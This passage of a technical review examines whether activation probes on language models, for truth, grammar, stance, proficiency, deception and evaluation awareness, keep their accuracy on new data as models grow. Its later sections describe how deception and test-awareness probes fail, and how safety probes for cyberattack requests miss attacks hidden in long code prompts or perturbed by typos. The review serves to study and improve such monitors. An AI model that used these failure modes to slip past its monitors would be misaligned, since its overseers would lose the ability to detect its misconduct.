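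The difference between the two sizes of Qwen2 closely follows the difference between their retrained probes. Retrained probes with five directions averaged 0.867 in the smaller model and 0.928 in the larger, so the target drop after joint training was about 2 points at both sizes. Retrained probes with eight directions averaged 0.898 and 0.934. Measured against these higher ceilings, the drop was 5.0 points in the smaller model and 2.9 in the larger. Better separability in the larger model therefore accounts for most or all of its advantage, depending on which ceiling is used.

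The evidence for a smaller drop in the larger model is somewhat better for Llama-3.2. Its joint probes improved by 7.0 points from the smaller model to the larger, while its retrained probes with eight directions improved by only 3.1, so the target drop fell from 14.1 points to 10.2. However, the frozen probes used five directions, which may account for part of each drop, and with only two models, the change could easily be due to chance.

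GPT-2 gained little from joint training, but Cho and colleagues reject the conclusion that a model needs at least a billion parameters to benefit, because every model they tested below that size was a base model and every larger one had instruction tuning, a form of post-training. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and had far less training data than the others. Comparisons within GPT-2, Llama-3.2 or Qwen2 do not mix the effects of size and instruction tuning, since the models in each family are either all base models or all instruction-tuned.

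### Probes that fail in large models

Truth probes can fail to transfer even in large models. In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues' probes failed to detect lies told to please the user. Post-training seems to be part of the reason, since probes transferred between these lies and other types of truth substantially better in the base versions of the Llama and Qwen models they examined than in the chat versions. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model could therefore make size look harmful when post-training is responsible.

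*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also finds that truth probes generally fail on new tasks, except between tasks with similar learned directions. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine between the two directions was below 0.5. A probe can still transfer fairly well at a cosine of 0.5. For round clusters, the frozen probe would keep half of the retrained probe's separation between true and false statements, so it would score about 0.79 where the retrained probe scores 0.95. At a cosine of 0.1, it would score only 0.57. If larger models do have more general truth directions, these cosines should rise with size within a model family, even where accuracy has reached its ceiling.

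*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a detector that reads signals from inside a model's layers without training a classifier. Within each model family, it detected truth consistently more accurately in larger models. But the paper tested transfer, by selecting signals on one dataset and applying them to another, only on Gemma-2-2B, so its results cannot show whether less accuracy is lost in transfer when the model is larger.

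## Does the pattern hold for concepts other than truth?

Truth probes usually get higher transfer scores on larger models, but it is less clear that they lose less accuracy when moved to a new dataset. Comparable studies of other concepts have mixed results. Probes on larger models seem to lose less accuracy in transfer when the concept is grammaticality, but not when it is a writer's language proficiency or an arguer's stance. The results for deception show no steady trend.

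### Stance and grammar on new topics

In an early comparison, *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) found larger losses in larger models. They used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, and trained some linear probes on the same mix of topics as the test set and others on different topics. Three of the four tasks were linguistic: identifying parts of speech, grammatical relations and names. The fourth was classifying arguments as for, against or neutral towards their topic. Scores are macro F1 (maximum 100), which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes.

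| Model | Parameters | Average gap, all four tasks | Stance, same topics → new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 12M | 4.6 points | 54.8 → 45.9 |
| BART | 121M | 5.1 points | 60.8 → 44.4 |
| Llama-2 | 13B | 7.2 points | 66.8 → 44.2 |
| Pythia | 12B | 8.8 points | 65.2 → 41.6 |
| Pythia, deduplicated data | 12B | 6.2 points | 66.1 → 50.4 |

Stance accounts for most of the difference. On the three linguistic tasks, Llama-2's average gap was 2.1 points and ALBERT's was 3.1. On stance, the large models scored at least 4 points higher than BART on familiar topics, but only the Pythia model trained on deduplicated text clearly outperformed it on new ones.

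That model is the same size as the other Pythia, so its 8.8-point advantage on new topics probably comes from removing repeated text from the training data. The comparison between the small and large models shows that a large in-distribution gain can come with no gain in transfer. It can't show that size itself widens the gap, because the models also differ in architecture, training objective and data.

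### Grammaticality

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that larger models help. Li and Kim tested 25 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Each probe was the difference between the mean activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, taken at the last token in the last layer.

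The main test used 40 datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones. Each dataset covers one construction, such as subject-verb agreement. Li and Kim trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40, which gives 1,600 combinations per model. They counted a combination as a success if the probe's accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was statistically significant.

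The success rate was 7.8% in the smallest Pythia model and 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Model size accounted for 59% of the variance between models. Only 40 of the 1,600 combinations use the same dataset for training and testing, so the success rate almost entirely measures transfer. The threshold for success is low, though, since a probe with 56% accuracy could pass.

The drop also depended on model size. Probes were on average 6.6 points more accurate on datasets about the same grammatical phenomenon than on datasets about a different one. This gap ranged from 2.1 to 11.0 points across models and was largest in small and mid-size models. A floor effect limits the gap in the smallest models, but a ceiling effect probably does not explain the smaller gap in larger ones. In five of the strongest models, successful probes on English sentences had an average accuracy of 66.6%, so same-phenomenon accuracy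 could have been much higher.

Larger models may be better at grammar, which would raise transfer accuracy even if the learned direction were no more general. In a second experiment that helps test this explanation, Li and Kim trained probes on LI-Adger, a collection of example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested them on 67 BLiMP datasets. For each pair of sentences, they checked whether the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher and whether the model assigned it a higher probability.

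The probe did worse than the probabilities in small models, by up to 13.4 points, but caught up in larger ones and sometimes did better, by up to 6.9 points. The correlation between the probe's advantage and the logarithm of model size was 0.79. If the probabilities reflect a model's grammatical ability, the probe's transfer accuracy improved faster with size than that ability did. Part of the effect may arise because the probability scores have less room to rise in good models.

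Li and Kim also tested whether the probes merely detect probable text, a problem that complicates truth probes. They trained the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, reversing the usual association between grammaticality and probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Success rates stayed close to their original level except in the smallest models, whose probes may rely more on probability.

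Probes on larger models did not consistently transfer better to other languages. Li and Kim trained probes on English in five strong models and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. The English probes' success rate was only slightly lower than that of probes trained on the target language in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, but much lower in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B thus handled this shift better than the larger OLMo-7B. Li and Kim point to Llama's multilingual training data as a likely reason.

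### Language proficiency

Judging how well someone writes in a foreign language is a harder test, because the texts differ in language, topic and marking method. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, labelled with five levels from beginner to advanced. For the in-distribution test, the researchers held out 20% of the combined essays. For the transfer test, they trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth, repeating this with each collection left out in turn.

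The score is quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ,

where Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays at level i that the probe places at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if predictions and labels were unrelated. A perfect probe scores 1 and an uninformative one about 0. Because chance is 0, the relative drop and the chance-corrected drop are the same.

Three of the models belong to the Qwen3-Embedding family, which converts text into vectors for tasks such as search. Each cell below averages results across five types of probe.

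| Model size | Best layer, in-distribution → transfer | Drop | All layers, in-distribution → transfer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.684 → 0.427 | 38% | 0.626 → 0.384 | 39% |
| 4B | 0.705 → 0.452 | 36% | 0.661 → 0.372 | 44% |
| 8B | 0.712 → 0.453 | 36% | 0.643 → 0.352 | 45% |

At the best layer, both scores rise slightly with model size and the drop hardly changes. Averaged over all layers, the transfer score falls with model size and the drop grows.

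The type of probe matters even more. As the models got larger, the drop grew from 34% to 40% to 44% for linear regression at the best layer, but shrank from 38% to 36% to 29% for a small neural network trained on the same task. Linear regression may have overfit more in the larger models. The activation vectors have 1,024 numbers in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest, while each transfer probe had only about 4,700 to 5,800 training essays. In the largest model, linear regression therefore has almost as many weights as essays and can easily fit accidental patterns unless regularization limits the weights.

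Differences between model families were again larger than the effect of size. E5-Large, another model with 0.6 billion parameters, had a drop of only 26% and an average transfer score of 0.481, higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Little of the transfer score requires a language model. A classifier that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446 in-distribution and 0.336 on new collections. Probes on the largest Qwen3 model beat it by 0.266 in-distribution but by only 0.117 on new collections, so they kept 44% of their advantage. Probes on the smallest model kept 38%, and those on the middle one kept 45%.

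The paper also examines residuals, the differences between predicted and true levels, for two probes on the 4-billion-parameter model. On familiar collections, the linear probe sometimes predicted levels beyond the ends of the scale, but it could still identify intermediate writers. On new collections, far more of its predictions fell outside the scale, and after layer 25 they carried little information about proficiency. Predictions on the new collections also became more evenly spread across the levels, although most of the essays were intermediate.

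The wide spread of predictions suggests that essays in a new collection vary along the learned direction for reasons unrelated to proficiency, such as topic or language. A probe that had only lost its signal could have predicted a middling level for everyone. The researchers similarly conclude that the probes learned features of the collections they trained on.

Such features help a probe on the in-distribution test. In the Italian collection, 96% of essays are at the second or third level, while in one of the English collections all but one are at the third level or above, so a probe that recognises the collection can make a good guess at the level. On a new collection, the probe has to rank writers within one group, which is harder even with a perfect direction. Misplaced cutoffs between levels would also lower kappa, so the 36% to 38% drops probably have several causes.

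### Deception

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports full transfer tables for four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The probes used logistic regression to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. One dataset consisted of factual questions with instructions to answer truthfully or falsely. Another involved characters who deceive in a roleplay. The third, from the MASK benchmark, contained answers that contradict what the model seems to believe.

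In-distribution AUROC was at least 0.98 for every dataset and size. The transfer scores were far lower:

| Source → target | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual → roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay → factual | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → factual | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
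| MASK → roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.418 |

Transfer improves slightly up to 12 billion parameters, as the average chance-corrected drop shrinks from 94% in the smallest model to 91% and then 85%. It is worst at 27 billion, where the drop is 116%. Kumar concludes that types of deception become more distinct as models grow. The roleplay probe's scores on MASK fit this conclusion, falling from 0.854 in the second-smallest model to 0.222 in the largest. The factual probe's scores on the same dataset don't fit it, because they rise sharply to 0.753 and then drop back.

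With 400 test examples, sampling error near chance is only about 0.06 either way, so it cannot explain such jumps, but the choice of layer might. Kumar used the layer where each probe did best on its source dataset. When nearly every layer is close to perfect, which one scores highest is partly accidental. For the factual dataset, the chosen layer was 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% of the way through the four models.

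To test this explanation, Kumar retrained the source probes at the target dataset's best layer in the two largest models. Average transfer fell by 0.048 at 12 billion parameters and by 0.028 at 27 billion. This rules out one remedy, but other layers could still do better. The starting averages for this test, 0.711 and 0.602, are higher than those in the table above and close to the averages with in-distribution scores included (0.716 and 0.612). Including those scores would make transfer look better than it was, but the largest model does worse with or without them.

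A second test kept the factual questions but asked the model to answer in one of eight styles, such as slang, poetry or a pirate's voice. From the smallest model to the largest, average AUROC was 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485. Kumar suggests larger models follow style instructions more closely and so overwrite the cues the probe learned.

Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. Average AUROC was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes that greater model size had appeared to hurt the probes because their training data was narrow.

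But the difference between the two sizes had already disappeared without the extra training data. In this experiment, the probes trained only on plain answers averaged 0.910 over the eight styles in the smaller model and 0.918 in the larger. Kumar attributes the larger model's improvement over the earlier 0.485 to a new choice of layer, 34 instead of 27. The smaller model's average also rose, from 0.759, so something else may have changed too. Adding styles to the training data improves the probes, but the larger model's disadvantage seems to depend at least partly on which layer is probed.

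These probes may also be detecting something other than deception. In 29% to 41% of the factual examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes detected these examples just as well as the lies, so they probably respond to the instruction to lie. If so, they may transfer poorly because models represent the three kinds of instruction differently, and the poor transfer would be weak evidence of how models represent lying.

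Model size can clearly affect in-distribution scores for deception on harder tasks. Kumar cites earlier work by Boxo and colleagues, whose probes were near chance on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 0.8 to 0.9 on models with 7 to 14 billion.

### Awareness of being tested

Researchers also probe for evaluation awareness, meaning information in the activations that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probe AUROC rises with size in four model families, roughly along a power law.

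*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) builds a difference-of-means probe from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts and tests it on a separate collection, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 11 models, so its main score is already a transfer score. A higher score in larger models would be evidence of better transfer, but calculating the drop from one dataset to the other also requires the score on held-out synthetic prompts. The same study finds that the depth at which the information appears shifts with size in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, but not in Llama 3.2, for which it has only two sizes. Probing every model at the same relative depth could therefore favour some sizes over others.

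Choosing the layer by its score on the target dataset creates a different bias. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each of six source datasets at each of 80 layers, and for each source dataset kept the probe that scored highest on the Situational Awareness Dataset. Those top scores are partly due to luck, so the researchers then validated the probes separately. A comparison of model sizes that used only the top scores would favor larger models, because they usually have more layers to choose from.

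Success on one target dataset may not carry over to others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested several such directions on four benchmarks, using a model built to study unspoken awareness of tests. One direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark but a median of 0.485 across all four. Several directions built from contrasting examples had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all of them scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

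### Attacks hidden in long inputs

Probes on large commercial models can fail under distribution shift as well. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks embedded in very long prompts full of computer code.

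| Classifier | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest window average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because it averages scores over the whole prompt. If m of n tokens belong to the attack, with average score A, and the rest have average score B, the probe's score is

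B + (m/n)(A − B).

A 1,000-token attack contributes half of the average over tokens in a 2,000-token prompt, but only about 0.1% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but many harmless tokens together can still outweigh the attack.

The second row shows that a linear direction can still respond to attacks in long prompts. This probe is trained in the same way as the first, but it scores a prompt by the highest value of a moving average instead of the overall mean. It catches nearly every attack but also raises many false alarms. The last probe in the table balances detection and false alarms better because it averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

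This study does not compare probes across model sizes, so it cannot show whether performance would have dropped less with a larger model. It does show that the way a probe combines its scores over tokens can cause a near-total loss of performance. Researchers comparing model sizes on texts of very different lengths would need to rule this out before attributing a drop to the representations.

### Where size makes a difference

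Of these concepts, only grammaticality shows both better transfer and a smaller drop from in-distribution performance in larger models. For stance, larger models had higher in-distribution scores but mostly did not transfer better. For proficiency, in-distribution scores rose slightly with size, but whether transfer improved depended on the layer and the type of probe. Deception probes in Gemma 3 were close to perfect in-distribution at every size, so only transfer could vary, and it varied irregularly with size. For evaluation awareness, the reported scores rise with size but do not show that the drop gets smaller.

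The largest model in the grammaticality study also has 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with 27 times for Gemma 3 and 13 times for the Qwen3 embedding models. Much of the improvement could occur below 1 billion parameters, a range that the other two comparisons barely cover. The BLiMP datasets also share a format and a clear definition of the label. The proficiency collections, by contrast, differ in language and marking method, and the deception datasets differ in what counts as deceptive. Larger models may therefore help mainly when the source and target datasets test the same concept.

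## Do true and false statements stay separable under rewording in larger models?

Most of the transfer scores so far come from frozen probes, which can fail on new text even when the model still separates true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues ruled this out by retraining their probes on every altered version of a dataset. Of the ten models they tested, the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, lost separability fastest as the text became less familiar. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that larger models have more robust representations, but the comparison relies on a slope whose scale may differ between models.

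### How the experiment works

The models came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The statements came from True-False, a set of simple claims on six topics, and from three question collections (TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU). Haller and colleagues turned each question in these collections into a statement by joining it to one of its possible answers.

They then altered the text automatically, using negation, Yoda's word order, machine translation and several levels of noise. The noise ranged from one to five random typing errors per statement, and from stray punctuation every 25 characters to every 5.

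For each version, they trained two new probes on the activations at the final token, one linear and one a small neural network. They compared these with P(True), a method that needs no training. For P(True), they showed the model six solved examples, asked it whether a statement was correct, and read the probabilities of the two possible answers.

To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

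perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Haller and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that a text is unlike it.

Finally, they plotted AUROC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of the dataset, and fitted a straight line. A steeper downward slope means separability falls faster as the text becomes less familiar.

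The line fits some changes better than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, typos, punctuation and Yoda-style word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUROC more. Negation changed neither, so the retrained probes still worked on negated statements, where frozen probes often fail.

### Steeper slopes in the largest Llama model

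Each cell gives the slopes for Llama at 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, in that order.

| Dataset | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.45, −0.43, −1.53 | −0.49, −0.46, −0.98 | −0.71, −0.64, −0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.75, −0.46, −2.22 | −0.64, −0.42, −2.14 | −1.29, −1.25, −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.73, −0.77, −1.77 | −0.77, −0.87, −1.42 | −0.79, −0.78, −0.73 |
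| MMLU | −1.30, −1.76, −5.30 | −1.13, −1.89, −3.35 | −1.76, −1.95, −0.92 |

Both types of probe have steeper slopes in the largest model than in the 8-billion-parameter model on all four datasets. The slopes don't change consistently between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the evidence that larger models do worse comes mainly from one model.

The slopes for that model are also imprecise. On True-False, the non-linear probe's slope has a standard error of 0.34, and the difference from the 8-billion-parameter model is about 3.2 standard errors. On MMLU, the standard error is 1.54 and the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. The other six differences are all smaller than two standard errors. All eight differences are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, though they come from the same two models and much of the same text.

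On True-False, by contrast, the slope for P(True) becomes shallower as the model grows, and the change from 8 to 70 billion parameters is about 2.6 standard errors. The largest model also has the shallowest slope on MMLU, but size makes little difference on the other two datasets. Haller and colleagues describe this as a slight benefit of scale.

The other two families with more than one size don't show the sharp change seen in Llama. These are the slopes for the non-linear probe:

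| Dataset | Gemma-3, 4B → 12B | OLMo-2, 7B → 13B |
|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.07 → −0.17 | −0.68 → −0.62 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.10 → −0.44 | −0.54 → −0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.05 → −0.17 | −0.66 → −0.50 |
| MMLU | 0.29 → 0.08 | −1.66 → −1.20 |

The larger Gemma model has the more negative slope on every dataset, but none of the differences exceeds 1.5 standard errors. In OLMo-2, the larger model does slightly better on three of the four datasets, but these differences are also well within the error.

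Gemma's apparent robustness may not be real. Seven of Gemma's eight linear-probe slopes are 0.00, with standard errors of 0.00. The slopes would look like this if rewording didn't affect the probe, but also if the probe scored 0.5 on every version of the text. The second explanation seems more likely, given how much the other models' scores changed.

A model doesn't have to be large to have a steep slope. The first OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, had slopes on True-False of −1.45 before post-training and −1.37 after, close to the −1.53 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

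### The excluded 1-billion-parameter model

Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, out of their comparison of sizes. Its AUROC on the original True-False statements was 0.59, compared with 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 for the larger models. They argue that a score this close to chance (0.5) has little room to fall, which would make the model's slope shallow.

This explanation fits P(True), where the model's slope is −0.12, but not the non-linear probe, where the slope is −0.71, steeper than at 3 or 8 billion parameters. The 0.59 may therefore refer to P(True) alone. If the non-linear probe started much higher, the floor effect is not a reason to exclude it.

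Including the smallest model would change the pattern. On True-False, the non-linear slopes would be −0.71, −0.45, −0.43 and −1.53, so robustness would first improve with size and then worsen. On MMLU, the slopes would be −0.47, −1.30, −1.76 and −5.30, so robustness would worsen with each increase in size.

### Slopes steeper than −1

Haller and colleagues call their measure a standardised slope. In a regression with one predictor, standardising usually means dividing each variable by its standard deviation. The slope then equals the correlation r, so it cannot be below −1. Values such as −1.53 and −5.30 must therefore be on some other scale.

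One possibility is that they scaled the variables using data pooled from several models. The slope for one model would then be

β = r · (s_A / s_P) · k,

where s_A and s_P are the standard deviations of that model's AUROCs and perplexities, and k is the same for every model. A slope can then be steep because AUROC varies a lot or because perplexity varies little.

The MMLU results also suggest that the axis scale is not fixed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slopes are −1.76 with the non-linear probe and −1.95 with P(True) in the main comparison, but −0.53 and −0.59 in a separate analysis. Both are smaller in magnitude by a factor of about 3.3, as they would be if only the scale of an axis had changed.

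That separate analysis compared all the questions with those the model answered correctly. AUROC was higher on the correctly answered questions, but the slope was no shallower, at −0.67 for both methods. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain why separability falls in this model.

The ordinary standardised slopes can be recovered from the published figures, because rescaling an axis changes a slope and its standard error by the same factor. If t is the slope divided by its standard error and n is the number of versions of the dataset, then

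r = t / √(t² + n − 2).

One of Haller and colleagues' significance tests implies that n is 12. With that value, the correlations are:

| Dataset and method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False, non-linear probe | −0.87 | −0.89 | −0.82 |
| True-False, P(True) | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.92 |
| MMLU, non-linear probe | −0.83 | −0.70 | −0.74 |
| MMLU, P(True) | −0.88 | −0.71 | −0.64 |

On True-False, both effects of size almost disappear. AUROC correlates with perplexity about equally strongly in all three models, so the effect of size comes from the ratio of the two spreads, s_A / s_P. The similar correlations do not show that the models are equally robust, because a correlation doesn't measure how far AUROC falls.

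### Perplexity depends on the model

Each model's perplexities come from its own predictions, so the same altered statement can fall at different points on the horizontal axis for different models. Larger models usually predict ordinary text better, so their perplexity on it is lower. In a hypothetical example, noise triples the perplexity of a set of statements in two models, from 20 to 60 in the small one and from 10 to 30 in the large one. AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.76 in both.

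| Model (invented) | Loss of AUROC | Rise in perplexity | Slope per unit of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 40 | −0.005 |
| Large | 0.20 | 20 | −0.010 |

The large model looks twice as brittle even though both models lose the same amount on the same text. Using the logarithm of perplexity would solve the problem in this example, because tripling perplexity adds the same amount to its logarithm whatever the starting value.

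Results for different MMLU topics in Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this effect. The average slope is −1.15 in the eight topics with an original perplexity below 8 and −0.41 in the nine topics above 16. The low-perplexity topics have steeper slopes even though they start with less separability to lose (an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.76).

Haller and colleagues take such results as a sign that familiar topics are not necessarily more robust. A narrower range of perplexities or the length of the text could also produce them. For example, the three high-school history topics have some of the steepest slopes, and their questions are several times longer than average.

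A measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on the tested model would avoid the problem. Haller and colleagues built one from Dolma, the public training data of the first OLMo models. They counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurs in Dolma, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Across the altered versions of True-False, this measure correlated with perplexity at −0.69.

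Haller and colleagues report slopes on the count-based axis only for OLMo-7B Instruct, so these slopes can't show whether the effect of size in Llama would hold there. The slopes were 0.91 for the non-linear probe and 0.36 for P(True), positive because higher counts mean more familiar text. They say the decline is stronger on this axis than with perplexity, but the perplexity slopes they compare it with, −0.46 and −0.64, match those they give for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo-7B Instruct's own perplexity slopes were −1.37 and −0.54, so its decline was weaker on the count-based axis.

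### The probes and the model's own answers

A narrower range of perplexities in the larger model cannot explain the whole result. The probes and P(True) use the same perplexities within each model, so a narrower range would make both slopes steeper. On True-False, the probe's slope became 3.6 times as steep from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but the slope for P(True) became shallower.

If the range of perplexities was 3.6 times narrower in the larger model, and the slopes for both methods are on the same scale, the non-linear probes would have lost about the same amount of AUROC in both models. P(True) would have lost only about a sixth as much in the larger model as in the smaller one. If the range was the same in both models, the larger model's probes did lose more AUROC.

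In both cases, the largest model's answers held up better relative to its probes than the smaller model's did. The probe's slope was about two thirds as steep as that of P(True) in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, but about four times as steep in the largest. This ratio also rose on the other three datasets.

If the 70-billion-parameter model's answers still separate true from false statements after rewording, the model must be able to recover the relevant information, which makes it harder to conclude that its knowledge is more brittle. The probes may use activations from the wrong layer or token, or may fit this model less well. They were trained without a penalty on large weights, and each of the model's activation vectors has 8,192 numbers, twice as many as in the 8-billion-parameter model.

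Comparing each model's AUROC on the same altered statements would avoid the need for perplexity. For example, if AUROC fell by the same amount on the French version for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, they would count as equally robust on that version, even if their slopes differed.

### The layers that the probes read

Haller and colleagues tested six layers in each of the larger models: 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover most of the second half of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, the first four are between 20% and 35% of the way through and the other two are in the last tenth, which leaves more than 40 consecutive layers in between untested.

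The untested layers aren't needed for the original True-False statements, where the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.98 without them, but they may matter for altered text. Haller and colleagues chose each layer by its score on the original statements and kept it for every altered version. If several layers score almost perfectly on the original statements, this method cannot identify which of them best separates true from false in altered text.

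Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that layers with similar scores on in-distribution data can differ greatly on new data. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question, or its summary of a text, was accurate. Their score is 1 for the best possible ranking of the outputs and 0 for a random one. Averaged over six models, probes on the middle layer scored 0.59 in-distribution and probes on the last layer scored 0.55. Probes trained on a different task scored 0.20 on the middle layer and 0.05 on the last.

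Probes transferred best at or near the middle layer in most of the models, though later layers did better in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The middle of Llama-3.1-70B would be layer 40, well inside the gap. These probes were frozen, so the result may not apply to retrained ones.

Some evidence also suggests that the gap may not matter. In *END*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to recognise whether a passage contains the information needed to answer a question. The probes stopped improving at around layers 10 to 15 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, despite the difference in depth. If truth follows the same pattern, layers 16 to 28 would be late enough in both models. But relevance to a question may be easier to detect than truth, and a layer where scores level off on ordinary text isn't necessarily the most robust to typos.

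### Typos near the token that the probe reads

The choice of token to probe may matter as much as the choice of layer. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how a single typo changes a model's activations. At the token with the typo, the activation vector rotated by 43° to 56° on average, with almost no change in length. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

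David and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect malicious requests in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it, without retraining, on messages with an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors, most of them near the end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the share of malicious messages it detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

David and colleagues reduced the loss in detection from 12.0 points to 0.6 by adding a short fixed text after each message and training the probe on activations at the end of that text. Training on messages with typos was less effective, leaving a loss of 3.7 points.

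This could help explain why P(True) and the probes disagree in Haller and colleagues' largest model. Their probes read the last token of the statement. In a short True-False statement, almost any typo is within 10 tokens of it, and frequent stray punctuation is even closer. P(True) is taken from the model's answer to a further question about the statement, so the effect of a typo has more tokens over which to fade. A larger model might also be better at using those extra tokens to recover the meaning, although no one has tested this.

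The extra tokens help more with some kinds of noise than others. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, averaging over the last 16 tokens lost 4.5 points of detection, compared with 0.9 for typos near the end. A small neural network that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, more than the 6.9 lost by the probe that read a single token. Haller and colleagues' heavier punctuation noise also runs through the whole statement.

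### When the new text is ordinary

Retrained probes can still work well when the new text comes from a different dataset rather than a damaged version of the old one. Stacey and colleagues compared probes trained on three summarisation datasets with probes trained on the target dataset, using Llama-3.1-8B. All were non-linear probes on the middle layer, with 1,800 training examples.

| Target dataset | Frozen probe, trained on summaries | Retrained probe |
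|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The retrained probes scored much higher on all three datasets, so the frozen probes did poorly mainly because they were moved between tasks. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain information about correctness when the dataset changes, but the relationship between the activations and correctness is different.

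This does not contradict Haller and colleagues' results. Science questions and trivia are ordinary English, so a retrained probe may only need to find a new direction. Stray punctuation every five characters may make it harder for the model to work out what a statement means, and retraining the probe can't restore information the model failed to extract.

Automatic changes can also alter a statement's meaning. A typo in a name or a chemical symbol may make a true statement false, and machine translations sometimes contain errors. David and colleagues used a language model to check their pairs of clean and altered messages, and it classified 94.6% of them as keeping the same intent.

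If altering the statements gave 10% of each class the wrong label, an AUROC of 0.98 would fall to 0.88 and one of 0.94 to 0.85, even if the activations were unaffected. The better model would lose slightly more because the wrong labels shrink each score's margin above 0.5 by the same proportion.

On longer answers, the way researchers judge correctness can make a frozen probe look useless. Stacey and colleagues tested probes on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, after training them on a mixture of nine other datasets. With AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, the frozen probe scored 0.04 and the retrained probe 0.39. When GPT-5 judged the same answers, the scores were 0.32 and 0.36, which removed nearly all of the gap. The retrained probe scored similarly under both methods, but the methods agreed less on which answers were correct than that similarity suggests.

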